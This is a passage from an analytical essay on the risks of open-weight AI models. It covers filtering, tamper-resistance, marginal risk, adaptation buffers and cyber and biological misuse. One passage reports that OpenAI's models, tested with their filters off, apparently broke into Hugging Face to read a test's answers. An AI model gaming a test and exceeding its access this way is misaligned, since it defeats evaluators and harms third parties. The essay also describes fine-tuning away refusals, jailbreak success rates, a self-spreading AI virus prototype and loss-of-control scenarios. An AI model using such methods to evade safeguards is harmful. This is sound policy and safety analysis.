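A model can use a fact from a document it is given, even if it didn't learn that fact in training. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 biology questions that a non-expert would find hard to answer unaided but trivial with the summary of the right scientific paper. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Adding circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing when a forbidden subject comes up, prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the summary.

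In 2025 O'Brien, the study's lead author, did not think this mattered much, because anyone with the right papers could read them without a model. He changed his mind in a later forum post (O'Brien, 2026). He writes that he knows how to code but still gets "tremendous uplift" from Claude agents that automate his experiments. An attacker with the right papers might likewise gain a great deal from an agent that can read them, plan the work and correct mistakes. O'Brien now worries that *Deep Ignorance* was too optimistic and that companies treat filtering as a robust solution. One commenter had seen little sign of open-model developers filtering at all, and asked which companies he meant.

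Nobody knows how large this gap in the defence is. Human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their own field, so a model that knows no virology may also make poor use of virology papers. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. Another commenter suggested that a clever model might work out the missing knowledge from ordinary chemistry and biology. Multiple-choice tests of small models can't show whether that is true either, and the worry grows as models get better at reasoning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences, but recommends against relying on it alone.

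The gap is probably wider for hacking than for biology. Much of what an attacker needs is in the target program, which the attacker can give to the model. For instance, GLM-5.3 built its Firefox exploits by working from fixes that the browser's developers had published.

### Sixteen open problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 technical problems that researchers need to solve, grouped by the stage at which a developer or outsider could act.

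| Stage | What researchers still need to work out |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which dangers filtering can prevent; how to filter accurately across languages, images and huge datasets; whether models can infer dangerous knowledge from harmless text |
| Training methods | How to remove knowledge so that retraining doesn't quickly restore it; whether developers can teach false beliefs about dangerous procedures without side effects; how to stop a model from using dangerous information it looks up |
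| Testing | How to measure resistance to tampering consistently; which changes to the weights show the worst case; which attacks are worth testing; how to test thousands of modified models |
| Gradual release | How to keep part of a model on the developer's servers without making it slow or easy to reconstruct; whether special hardware or encryption could restrict its use |
| Tracing | How to identify a model found in circulation, work out what people have changed, and verify how a developer trained it |

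Some of these ideas are far from practical. Existing systems for running an encrypted model can handle only tens of millions of weights, a tiny fraction of what Kimi K3 has. A model restricted to certain hardware, or kept partly on a server, would also not yet be fully open. Casper and colleagues suggest these measures as steps before release, when a developer can still change its plans.

Testing safeguards requires less new science. A developer that plans to publish its weights can retrain the model the way an attacker would and see what it can then do. When their paper appeared in March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release. Without these tests, outsiders can't tell whether a safeguard would last more than a few hours after release. The safeguards team at the UK AI Security Institute considers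 filtering the training data and auditing models with full access to the weights the two most important measures for open models.

### Whether open developers adopt these methods

Even a perfect technique would protect only the models of developers who used it, so the weakest-link problem returns one step later.

The usual reply is that safety techniques are easy to copy. Filtering does take little computing power. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data in about a day and a half on 80 data-centre chips, and publicly released the code and models. The bigger drawback may be lost ability. Few customers would miss a chatbot's knowledge of dangerous viruses, but many pay for coding ability, and a model learns to write software and to attack it from much of the same training data. Open developers therefore have less reason to resist filtering out dangerous biology than hacking.

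There is some evidence that techniques spread between open and closed developers. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the 2025 update that closed developers frequently adopt methods from open ones, and that improvements in closed systems often inform open research. The UK AI Security Institute says that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, which have all published open models, have looked into filtering, but they have released few details. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists safer open models as a priority, although it is much harder for developers to give up some of a product's ability than to agree on what to study.

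Moonshot is the clearest case of an open developer limiting a dangerous capability before releasing a model's weights. It said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights for K3.1 Pro that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company had noticed that the model got better at hacking as training continued, though nobody had set out to teach it that. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score. Moonshot removed both but kept the general coding tasks.

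To measure the effect, Moonshot gave the model recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, together with the source code and a short hint. A version trained with the security material built a working exploit within three attempts for 90.5 per cent of the flaws. The released version did so for 81 per cent, failing about twice as often, but it was still much better at the task than K3.

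This was a weak trial of the approach in *Deep Ignorance*. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so Kimi's developers could not remove what the model had already learned in pretraining. Their comparison also does not show how much retraining would restore the lost ability. O'Brien calls the results "pretty weak" and writes that someone could plausibly accuse Moonshot of "safetywashing". Moonshot's principle also allows its models to become more dangerous over time. The company justified the release partly by saying that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This standard becomes easier to meet whenever closed developers release something stronger.

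Still, Moonshot, a leading open developer, used a known safety technique, gave up some of its model's ability and published the size of the effect. This is evidence against the idea that safety research never leaves the companies and institutes that produce it, though it is unclear whether Moonshot took the technique from published work. Filtering was already well known, and AsiaOne notes that a week before the announcement China had proposed banning exports of technology for generating malware with AI.

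A company's safeguards might also limit the abilities of a competitor's model, even if the competitor doesn't cooperate. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve K3. The news site The Decoder suggests that this could explain why K3 did well on general tests but poorly at building exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain few examples of such work to learn from. This explanation is speculative, and any such protection was brief. Within about three months, Moonshot's own training had produced K3.1 Pro, which was much better at building exploits.

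Company research can therefore be useful beyond the company, but less reliably than its defenders might hope. It is most promising for specialised biological knowledge, where the effects of filtering last longest and filtering costs developers little. It has done much less to prevent the use of open models for hacking, and refusals offer almost no protection against someone willing to retrain the model or download a version someone else has retrained. Some of the best work on open models also comes from outside the large companies. *Deep Ignorance*, for example, was a project of the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford.

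O'Brien thinks open developers are "only now barely investing" in filtering, the simplest method available. But only a handful of companies publish models near the frontier, so a technique would cover most of the strongest new ones if a few of these companies adopted it. An attacker would then have to break the safeguards, find a developer that chose not to use them, or settle for an older model published without them.

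## Whether wider access leads to more harm

An attacker can already download a model that is a few months behind the frontier and has no working safeguards. The argument against unilateral safety efforts relies on the assumption that one such model is enough for an attacker to cause serious harm. That depends partly on what the attacker could have done without the model, and partly on how much the same model helps defenders. Some attacks also require laboratory skills or other things that an attacker can't download.

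### Marginal risk

A language model can describe the viruses behind past pandemics, but much of the same information is on Wikipedia. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what closed models and older technologies already make possible. Their six-step method adapts threat modelling from computer security. The table applies it to one of their examples, sexual images of real people made without their consent.

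| Step | What the analyst works out | Altered sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | Individuals, or groups on sites such as Reddit and Telegram, make images of people they know or of public figures |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this harm happens without open models | People have long used Photoshop and face-swapping tools; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 such images of women |
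| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Social media platforms can take images down, and a non-profit coordinates removals |
| 4. Marginal risk | What open models add | Users can retrain a model to depict a particular person and pass it to people with no technical skill |
| 5. New defences | How easily society could respond | The models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is not feasible; acting against specially tailored models and the images themselves is |
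| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions could be wrong | Safer future models would not remove the old ones, and abusers can move to anonymous or encrypted platforms |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerably to this harm. They reached the opposite conclusion about automated searches for software vulnerabilities. In February 2024 they knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models for such searches. Attackers already had good automated tools, and defenders could run the same searches first. The paper stated that this conclusion assumed defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions were in doubt by the autumn of 2026, so the conclusion about hacking needs to be reassessed, though the conclusion about images still looks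 right.

Kapoor and colleagues also used the six steps to assess seven earlier studies of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies had not shown how much open models added to the dangers they described, though the dangers may still be real. The six-step method does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Kapoor and colleagues also left AI takeover out of their analysis.

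### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI used marginal risk to help decide whether to publish its open model gpt-oss in August 2025. Other developers had estimated the danger of an open release by counting how often the model refused harmful requests, but that count is a poor measure of danger when anyone can remove the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker who had machine learning expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

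The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable. For biology, they trained it on specialist questions and spotting errors in laboratory procedures, and gave it a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges from security competitions. They compared the results with o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and in biology also with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

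On OpenAI's biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though often only slightly. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek's model. It remained far below human experts at troubleshooting laboratory procedures, even after training for that task. The extra training in hacking barely helped. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the attacks on simulated networks without hints.

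OpenAI classes a model as "High" risk in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It had judged o3 to be below that level, and its internal safety advisers concluded that the retrained gpt-oss was too, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company also found that on most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models but would not significantly advance them.

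The comparison was uneven, because the researchers did not retrain the rival open models or give them the same tools. They probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models, so the true margin was probably smaller than it looked. But a real attacker could also use more training data and better software with OpenAI's model, or train it on the biology texts that the company had filtered out. OpenAI was also judging its own product, though this was still a much more serious test than counting refusals.

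### When every release adds only a little

Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of open releases could bring capabilities to a dangerous level even if no single release is a clear jump. Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases can add up to a large one, even if each seems acceptable by itself.

Suppose that developers consider a release acceptable if it raises expected harm by no more than 10 per cent over what existing models already allow. Ten successive releases could each pass this test and together raise expected harm to about 2.6 times its original level. Since nobody can recall published weights, every release permanently raises the baseline for the next.

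The reasoning can also be circular. If two developers finish equally dangerous models in the same week, each can truthfully say that its own release would add no danger because the other is about to publish, even though the two releases together add all of it. New closed models also raise the baseline. Moonshot, for example, defended K3.1 Pro by pointing to stronger closed models that had been public for three months.

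A developer that publishes a model can make the futility claim by saying that others already offer the same thing. This can be a good answer when the question is whether withholding that particular model would protect anyone. But it does not settle whether developers as a group should keep publishing stronger models, and a developer that uses it as a general policy never has a reason to stop.

Open models have come a long way by such steps. In August 2025, gpt-oss could not finish a simulated network attack unaided. In July 2026, Kimi K3 completed such an attack on a different network in one of ten runs, and by October GLM-5.3 was building working browser exploits. Closed models had already done better than each of these open models before its release. A fixed limit, such as OpenAI's "High" threshold, avoids the problem if the developer keeps to it when competitors do not. Wallace and colleagues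 expected that even small open models could eventually cross that threshold if progress continued at a similar pace.

### Cyberattacks

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best-known evidence that defenders need capable models without restrictions. Schneier explains that OpenAI was testing how well its models could turn software flaws into working attacks, so it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. The models apparently broke into Hugging Face to read the answers to the test. Although no safeguards hindered the attacker, the restrictions on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hindered Hugging Face, which had to use Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 for its analysis.

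GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the best closed models at hacking, but it was good enough for this work. The investigators already had the malicious code and needed help understanding it, and understanding code is easier than finding an unknown flaw.

This is only one case, and the attacking models were closed, so it doesn't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers. It also doesn't show that defenders need open weights, because OpenAI or Anthropic could lift the restrictions for organisations they have vetted. Schneier writes that some American companies had such access, and he suspects that Hugging Face was excluded because of its French origins. Any vetting scheme will leave out some people who deserve access, and a company under attack may not have time to apply. An open model is immediately available to both the company and its attackers.

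Attackers can benefit from open models too, as Epoch AI showed when it used GLM-5.3 to build Firefox exploits from fixes that had not yet reached users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the exploits worked on every version released between 17 September and 26 October. If a victim simply visited a web page, the attacker could read files on their computer. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. The researchers described the work as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards interrupted them.

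Closed models could do this before open ones. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built working exploits for 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes and had also succeeded against Windows, whose source code is not public. In the autumn, people without access to a restricted model became able to do it too. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, depending on the technique, whereas the same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

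Each successful attack in the Firefox experiment cost only about $1,000 in computing, but the whole project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic test environment. The researchers spent about as much again on Google's Chrome browser without success, though they don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better prompts or stronger open models. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on a second, previously unpublished flaw, which Mozilla repaired on 27 October after Epoch reported it. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models favour attack or defence overall.

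Defenders are finding many flaws too. Organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, and EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave Mozilla suggested fixes for the flaws its model had found. Each fix eventually makes the software safer, but it can also help attackers find the flaw and exploit it before users install the update. Delivering fixes quickly therefore matters more as defenders find more flaws. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, but Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough and suggest that projects keep fixes private until they are ready to ship them.

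Wider access therefore probably means more cyberattacks, but the damage depends heavily on the target. A browser that updates itself is exposed to a known flaw for days, while a hospital or water company with old equipment may be exposed for years. One capable open model could well be enough to attack such a target successfully.

### Biological weapons

Amodei expects biology to favour attackers much more strongly, because a model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly while defence takes years. In Anthropic's July statement, he gives Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to accelerate COVID-19 vaccines, as an example of the best case for defence.

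A software company can write one fix and send it to every user, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to each person. An open model might help design the vaccine but would do much less to speed up these later steps. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

The less certain part of Amodei's argument is how much a model would help the attacker. Kapoor and colleagues cite two early studies in which language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with using the internet. They add that information may not be the main obstacle. Those studies tested models that are now very old, and by 2025 several companies could no longer rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices. Still, knowing what to do in a laboratory is different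 from being able to do it, and gpt-oss's weakness at troubleshooting suggests that it was worse at giving practical help than at providing facts.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies that most bioterrorists have been very bad at it. The median non-state incident on Wikipedia's list killed no one, and the list leaves out people caught before they released anything. The classic agents, such as anthrax, ricin and botulinum, don't spread from person to person in a way that would let an attack grow.

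Alexander does not rule out a catastrophic attack, but he expects a small one to come first and provoke a ban on open models, because AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. The first sign might be an anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one. He also addresses the objection that attacks may be too rare to give this warning. He answers that AI would probably make them more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would alarm governments enough.

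The median death toll is a poor guide to this danger. If one attack in a hundred killed a million people and the other ninety-nine killed nobody, the median would be zero, but the average would be 10,000 deaths. Past attackers may also have failed because they lacked expertise, which a capable model could supply. Although the record is good evidence that bioterrorism has been difficult, it is weaker evidence that it will stay that way.

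A ban after a small attack would also come too late for the models already in circulation, but it could stop developers from publishing stronger ones. That would be valuable if the existing models could only help with small attacks. Alexander's plan therefore depends on the first alarming incident happening before anyone has published a model that could help with much worse attacks, and nobody knows whether it will.

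### What each harm requires

Some harms require only a model's output, such as a picture, a persuasive email or a set of instructions. The model need not be very capable and may run on an ordinary computer. Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that combats child sexual abuse material, which has observed that offenders still prefer open models for making it. The models run offline on the offender's device, where detection is unlikely. Better closed models make no difference to this harm because the old open ones already do what the offenders want.

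Fraudulent emails are equally easy to produce, but existing defences work better against them. A spam filter can catch a scam whether a person or a machine wrote it, and the criminal still has to collect the money.

Advice on biological weapons would also take little computing, since a user might need only a few hundred answers. But the model would have to be much more capable, and the user would still have to obtain the materials and succeed in the laboratory. Limits on computing are unlikely to stop that user, but a company that screens DNA orders might.

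Other attacks need a lot of inference compute, because the model has to read a great deal of code or try many times. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need about 367 attempts at each problem to solve three quarters of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching a private copy of open-source software for flaws, but would probably attract attention on a live system. Criminal groups and governments can afford the compute more easily than individuals can, and a supplier could cut off attackers who rent their computers.

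Attackers might get around that by stealing the computing power. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype virus that researchers built with open models. It uses AI to break into computers, then runs the AI on their chips to work out how to infect more machines. Its operator would not have to pay for computing or keep an account with anyone. Such a virus presumably needs machines with suitable chips, which would limit how capable a model it could use and how far it could spread.

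The most demanding attacks require the best existing model, or one close to it. If a bank has searched for its own weaknesses with the latest closed model, an attacker using an open model from six months earlier has to find something the better model missed. That can happen, because a single serious flaw left unfixed is enough for an attack. But the open model helps the attacker much less than it would against a bank that had done nothing.

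### Self-improving AI

Loss of control, at least in its most extreme form, may also require the best model. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) considers the greatest danger to be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more powerful successors until nobody can contain them. The author, who works for a company that serves open models, argues that current open models will not start this process because they are not intelligent enough and cannot work independently for long enough. Smaller developers also lack the enormous computing power that AI research requires. The leading companies have that computing power and unreleased models that are well ahead of any open one. The author therefore wants governments to stop frontier development and does not think this requires banning open models.

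Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten supports part of this view. In 2016, he objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because he imagined AI as a set of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone who had them to become a frontier developer. Modern model weights worry him less because he thinks people can use them but not improve on them. That is too strong, since users do improve open models by retraining them, but few could do the research needed to build the next generation. He also thinks that if closed models were safe, defenders would keep the advantage even after equally capable open models appeared.

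The post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models…*, which objects to forecasts that leave out open models, takes the opposing view, arguing that open models may be much more dangerous if the leading companies slow down. It criticises *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast, for not mentioning what open models can do by mid-2028, when the public gets access to superintelligent AI in the version where companies slow down. The post accepts that a slowdown could reduce the danger inside the leading companies. But if those companies stopped while everyone else continued, the strongest model in the world might soon be an open one. The proposal by danielms works only if it applies to whichever developers are leading at the time, including those in China.

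People could lose control of an AI even if it cannot improve itself. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*, the February 2026 reply to Amodei, points out that many open developers add few significant guardrails. A user could deliberately release something like the prototype virus, which might be very difficult to stop even if it never became more intelligent. That would be serious, but much less so than an AI that nobody on Earth can contain. On present evidence, danielms is probably right about where the most extreme danger will appear first, and the critics are right that milder failures could come from open models sooner.

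### Which harms fit the premise

The table gives a judgement for each harm as of December 2026. "Enough" means that an open model makes the harm possible when combined with what many attackers already have or can easily get.

| Harm | Is one capable open model enough? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images made without consent | Yes | A modest model on a personal computer does the job, and it gives victims almost no protection |
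| Scams | Partly | Models make scams easier to produce, but filters and banks can still stop many |
| Hacking of poorly maintained systems | Often | Known flaws stay open for a long time |
| Hacking of well-defended systems | Usually not | Defenders can use better models and repair flaws first |
| A deliberate pandemic | Unproven | The attacker still needs materials and practical skill, but defence is slow |
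| Runaway self-improving AI | Not yet | It probably needs a frontier model and enormous computing power |

A harm can move from one category to another as open models improve. In April 2026, building a complete browser exploit required the best closed model, but by October an open model could do it. The practical obstacles to making a biological weapon may fall more slowly, because some of them cannot be solved on a computer. But a judgement that open models are not yet too dangerous applies only to the models tested, and developers will publish stronger ones.

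## From "not enough" to "pointless": what delay is worth

Open models have so far caught up with closed ones within months, so a company that keeps a dangerous capability private usually delays its spread but doesn't prevent it. The claim that restraint is pointless therefore depends on its extra premise, that restraint doesn't change the chance, timing or size of the harm.

The argument's claim about timing is hard to defend. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April 2026, attackers could have used the model that week. Instead they had to wait until at least late summer for an open model with similar abilities. Whether the delay made harm less likely or less severe depends mainly on how other people used the extra months.

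### "If I don't, someone else will"

The futility claim resembles an old excuse. In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons on the grounds that someone else would otherwise do it. Glover judges acts mainly by their consequences, so he can't dismiss the excuse outright. If the replacement would do the same work equally well, turning the job down has no direct effect. But he argues that people who use the excuse tend to overlook indirect effects, such as the example a refusal sets.

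Glover also considers harms that many people cause together. In his best-known example, 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans for lunch. If every bandit steals one bowl, each has taken one villager's lunch. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can notice what any single bandit did, but the villagers all go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit has caused a hundredth of the harm. He does not extend this rule to all-or-nothing cases such as elections, where one more vote for a side that loses by thousands changes nothing.

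In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference, since the man would have died anyway. Parfit argues that an act can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. He also argues that it is a mistake to ignore a tiny chance when the stakes are very high or when people take the same chance repeatedly. For example, a nuclear engineer cannot ignore a one-in-a-million chance that a component will develop a fault on any given day if the reactor has thousands of such components.

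Some of this carries over to AI companies. Fraud is like the beans because it consists of many separate losses, and a filter that stops a few criminals prevents a few of those losses. Parfit's point about tiny chances applies to a deliberate pandemic, where even a slight reduction in the yearly risk is valuable because the harm would be so large. Two developers who publish equally dangerous models in the same week resemble his two shooters, since neither can excuse itself by pointing to the other.

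However, the example of the shooters is about blame. It gives a developer a reason not to publish, but if the other developer publishes anyway, nobody is any safer. A government choosing between restricting models and stockpiling vaccines needs to know what each would achieve. Parfit's principle therefore answers the developer who says that others already offer the same thing, but it doesn't refute the futility claim.

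Glover's indirect effects are relevant to that claim, and they are larger for a company or a state than for a scientist. A weapons laboratory can choose among thousands of applicants, few of whom will hear that one person refused. Only a handful of companies can build a frontier model, and they watch each other closely enough that several copied Anthropic's safety framework. A state can also offer to hold back if other states do the same.

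The excuse that "someone else will" also assumes that the replacement is identical. In practice, someone else often does it several months later, perhaps with different precautions.

### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner makes the best-developed case for delay in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, accepts much of the critics' reasoning. She expects advanced AI to make very harmful attacks easier, thinks some people will attempt them, and agrees that a single success could be catastrophic. But she thinks that trying to indefinitely keep such models from spreading would fail and threaten people's freedom.

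Toner's reason is that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of reproducing any given level of ability falls quickly. A policy aimed at the frontier can concentrate on a few enormous projects, but one meant to stop novices from getting help with smallpox has to restrict a fixed level of ability, which more people can afford every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with a few large facilities and end up watching anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

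She proposes treating the gap between the first dangerous model and its widely available equivalents as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. AISI similarly describes the lag it measured in July as preparation time for defenders.

Developers can lengthen a buffer by keeping new capabilities private for a while, which Toner supports. A buffer can also start earlier if forecasters predict a capability clearly enough for work to begin before any model has it. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer for help with known pathogens had already started this way, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful assistance.

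Toner does not promise that the strategy will work. AI might advance so fast that several new threats arrive together, or the operators of power and water systems might be unable to change their practices in time. Someone might also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without notice. She excludes loss of control from her argument because people have long experience adapting to dangerous tools but none adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

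*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) made a related case a year earlier. Most proposals for managing AI risk try to change what models can do or who can get them. The paper recommends complementing these with more work on adaptation, meaning measures that reduce the harm from a capability after it has spread. Such measures can help people avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For example, prosecuting hackers might deter an attack on a hospital's computers, up-to-date software might block it, and good backups would let the hospital reopen sooner.

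The paper defines resilience as the capacity to adapt. This is a more demanding aim than completing a list of repairs, because every big advance in closed models starts a new buffer. A country that took six months to organise its response to the last advance would lose too much time if it started from nothing with each new one.

### The restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview tested the idea in practice. On 7 April, the company announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not offer the model to the public. It gave access to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD,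 an operating system known for its security, and another in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in June the company invited about 150 more organisations, many of which provide services such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

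Organisations that could repair their own software moved quickly. According to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic has not published how many of the flaws in its partners' software are now fixed, and outsiders can't count them. Cornelißen points out in *Glasswing* (2026) that when a company like Microsoft quietly repairs its own product, the repair does not appear in Anthropic's public figures.

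By contrast, open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, had patched 75 of the about 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to their maintainers by 22 May. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic's dashboard for this work (Anthropic, 2026) listed 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November. Outside firms had checked 6,376 and confirmed 94 per cent of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers and knew of patches for 629, or about 12 per cent.

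Two days later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's June successor to Mythos Preview, on new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that on one small company network, K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. K3.1 Pro never refused, and each of its successful attacks cost about $42, but it faced no human defenders.

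When this model became available to everyone, about 4,450 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported had no known patch. That number overstates the failure. Most of the entries on Anthropic's public list had been there for less than two months, and the usual deadline for a repair is 90 days. Anthropic had also sent 3,225 reports without an independent check, so some were mistaken, and many others were minor. Cornelißen mentions an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 per cent of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

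In another respect the number understates the danger, because a patch protects only those who install it. Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology programme, reports that the median time to fully resolve flaws on the US government's list of actively exploited flaws has risen from 32 to 43 days, but attackers often begin exploiting a newly published flaw within hours.

The security company VulnCheck judged the project harshly in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counts only 217 fixes and 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, about half a per cent of the year's total. Attackers had exploited two of them. But VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and Cornelißen shows that the 217 fixes leave out most of the patches Anthropic knows about. The low number of attacks might mean that the flaws were of little use to criminals,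 or that defenders fixed the useful ones in time, which was the purpose of the project.

VulnCheck is more convincing about the burden on maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of the 34 reports they had published did not describe vulnerabilities. Finding flaws has become easy, but a person still has to check each report and write a fix that doesn't break something else.

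For Mozilla and organisations like it, this history contradicts the futility claim. By November, an attacker with K3.1 Pro could no longer use those 271 flaws against anyone with an up-to-date browser. How much the restriction itself contributed is less clear. Aspen Digital reports that the engineer Niels Provos reproduced some of Mythos's findings with older Claude models that anyone could buy. Defenders might therefore have found many flaws without special access. But Mozilla's tenfold increase suggests that the stronger model mattered, and publishing it in April would have given attackers the same advantage on the same day.

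### What a few months can achieve

The value of delay depends on how fast defenders fix weaknesses. Suppose, for illustration, that they fix 10 per cent of the remaining weaknesses each month, so that 0.9ᵐ of the original weaknesses are still open after *m* months. A four-month lag then leaves 66 per cent open when attackers get the capability, and a ten-month lag leaves 35 per cent. The table gives the share still open at other repair speeds.

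| Fixed each month | 4-month lag | 7-month lag | 10-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 70% | 60% |
| 10% | 66% | 48% | 35% |
| 20% | 41% | 21% | 11% |

Doubling the speed of repair helps about as much as doubling the lag. Defenders who fix 20 per cent of the remaining flaws each month have 41 per cent left after four months, while those who fix 10 per cent need eight months to reach 43 per cent. If nobody fixes anything, even a ten-year lag is useless. The claim that a few months are worth nothing is therefore true for a clinic that never updates its computers, but not for Firefox.

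Even if defenders close most weaknesses, a particular target may still be unprotected, because an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose a network starts with five weaknesses, any of which would let an attacker in, and each open weakness has an independent 10 per cent chance of being fixed each month. The chance that at least one remains is over 99 per cent after four months and 88 per cent after ten. For a network with a single weakness, the figures are 66 and 35 per cent. Delay helps well-kept systems most. Neglected ones need either far more time or a different kind of protection, such as disconnecting old equipment from the internet.

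Some defences take years to build and do little until they are complete. Building factories that can quickly produce a new vaccine might take three years. With a four-month lag, people would be exposed for 32 months before the factories were ready, and with a ten-month lag for 26 months. Neither lag is enough, but the longer one lowers the risk. If the chance of an attack is 1 per cent in each exposed month, the chance of at least one is about 27 per cent with the four-month lag and 23 per cent with the ten-month lag.

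Even here, the longer lag removes part of the risk, so it isn't pointless. Starting early would reduce the risk more. If a clear forecast led the government to begin building a year before the first dangerous model existed, the chance would fall to 18 per cent with the four-month lag and 13 per cent with the ten-month lag.

### Waiting for the first disaster

Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten would wait for a first, limited disaster to build public support for restricting open models. He thinks the public resents even small burdens imposed to prevent a future danger, but demands strong action, perhaps too strong, after a disaster. His examples include the attacks of 11 September 2001 and COVID-19. Because campaigners have limited influence, he would have them push for early action "only when waiting until the first foreshock would be too late".

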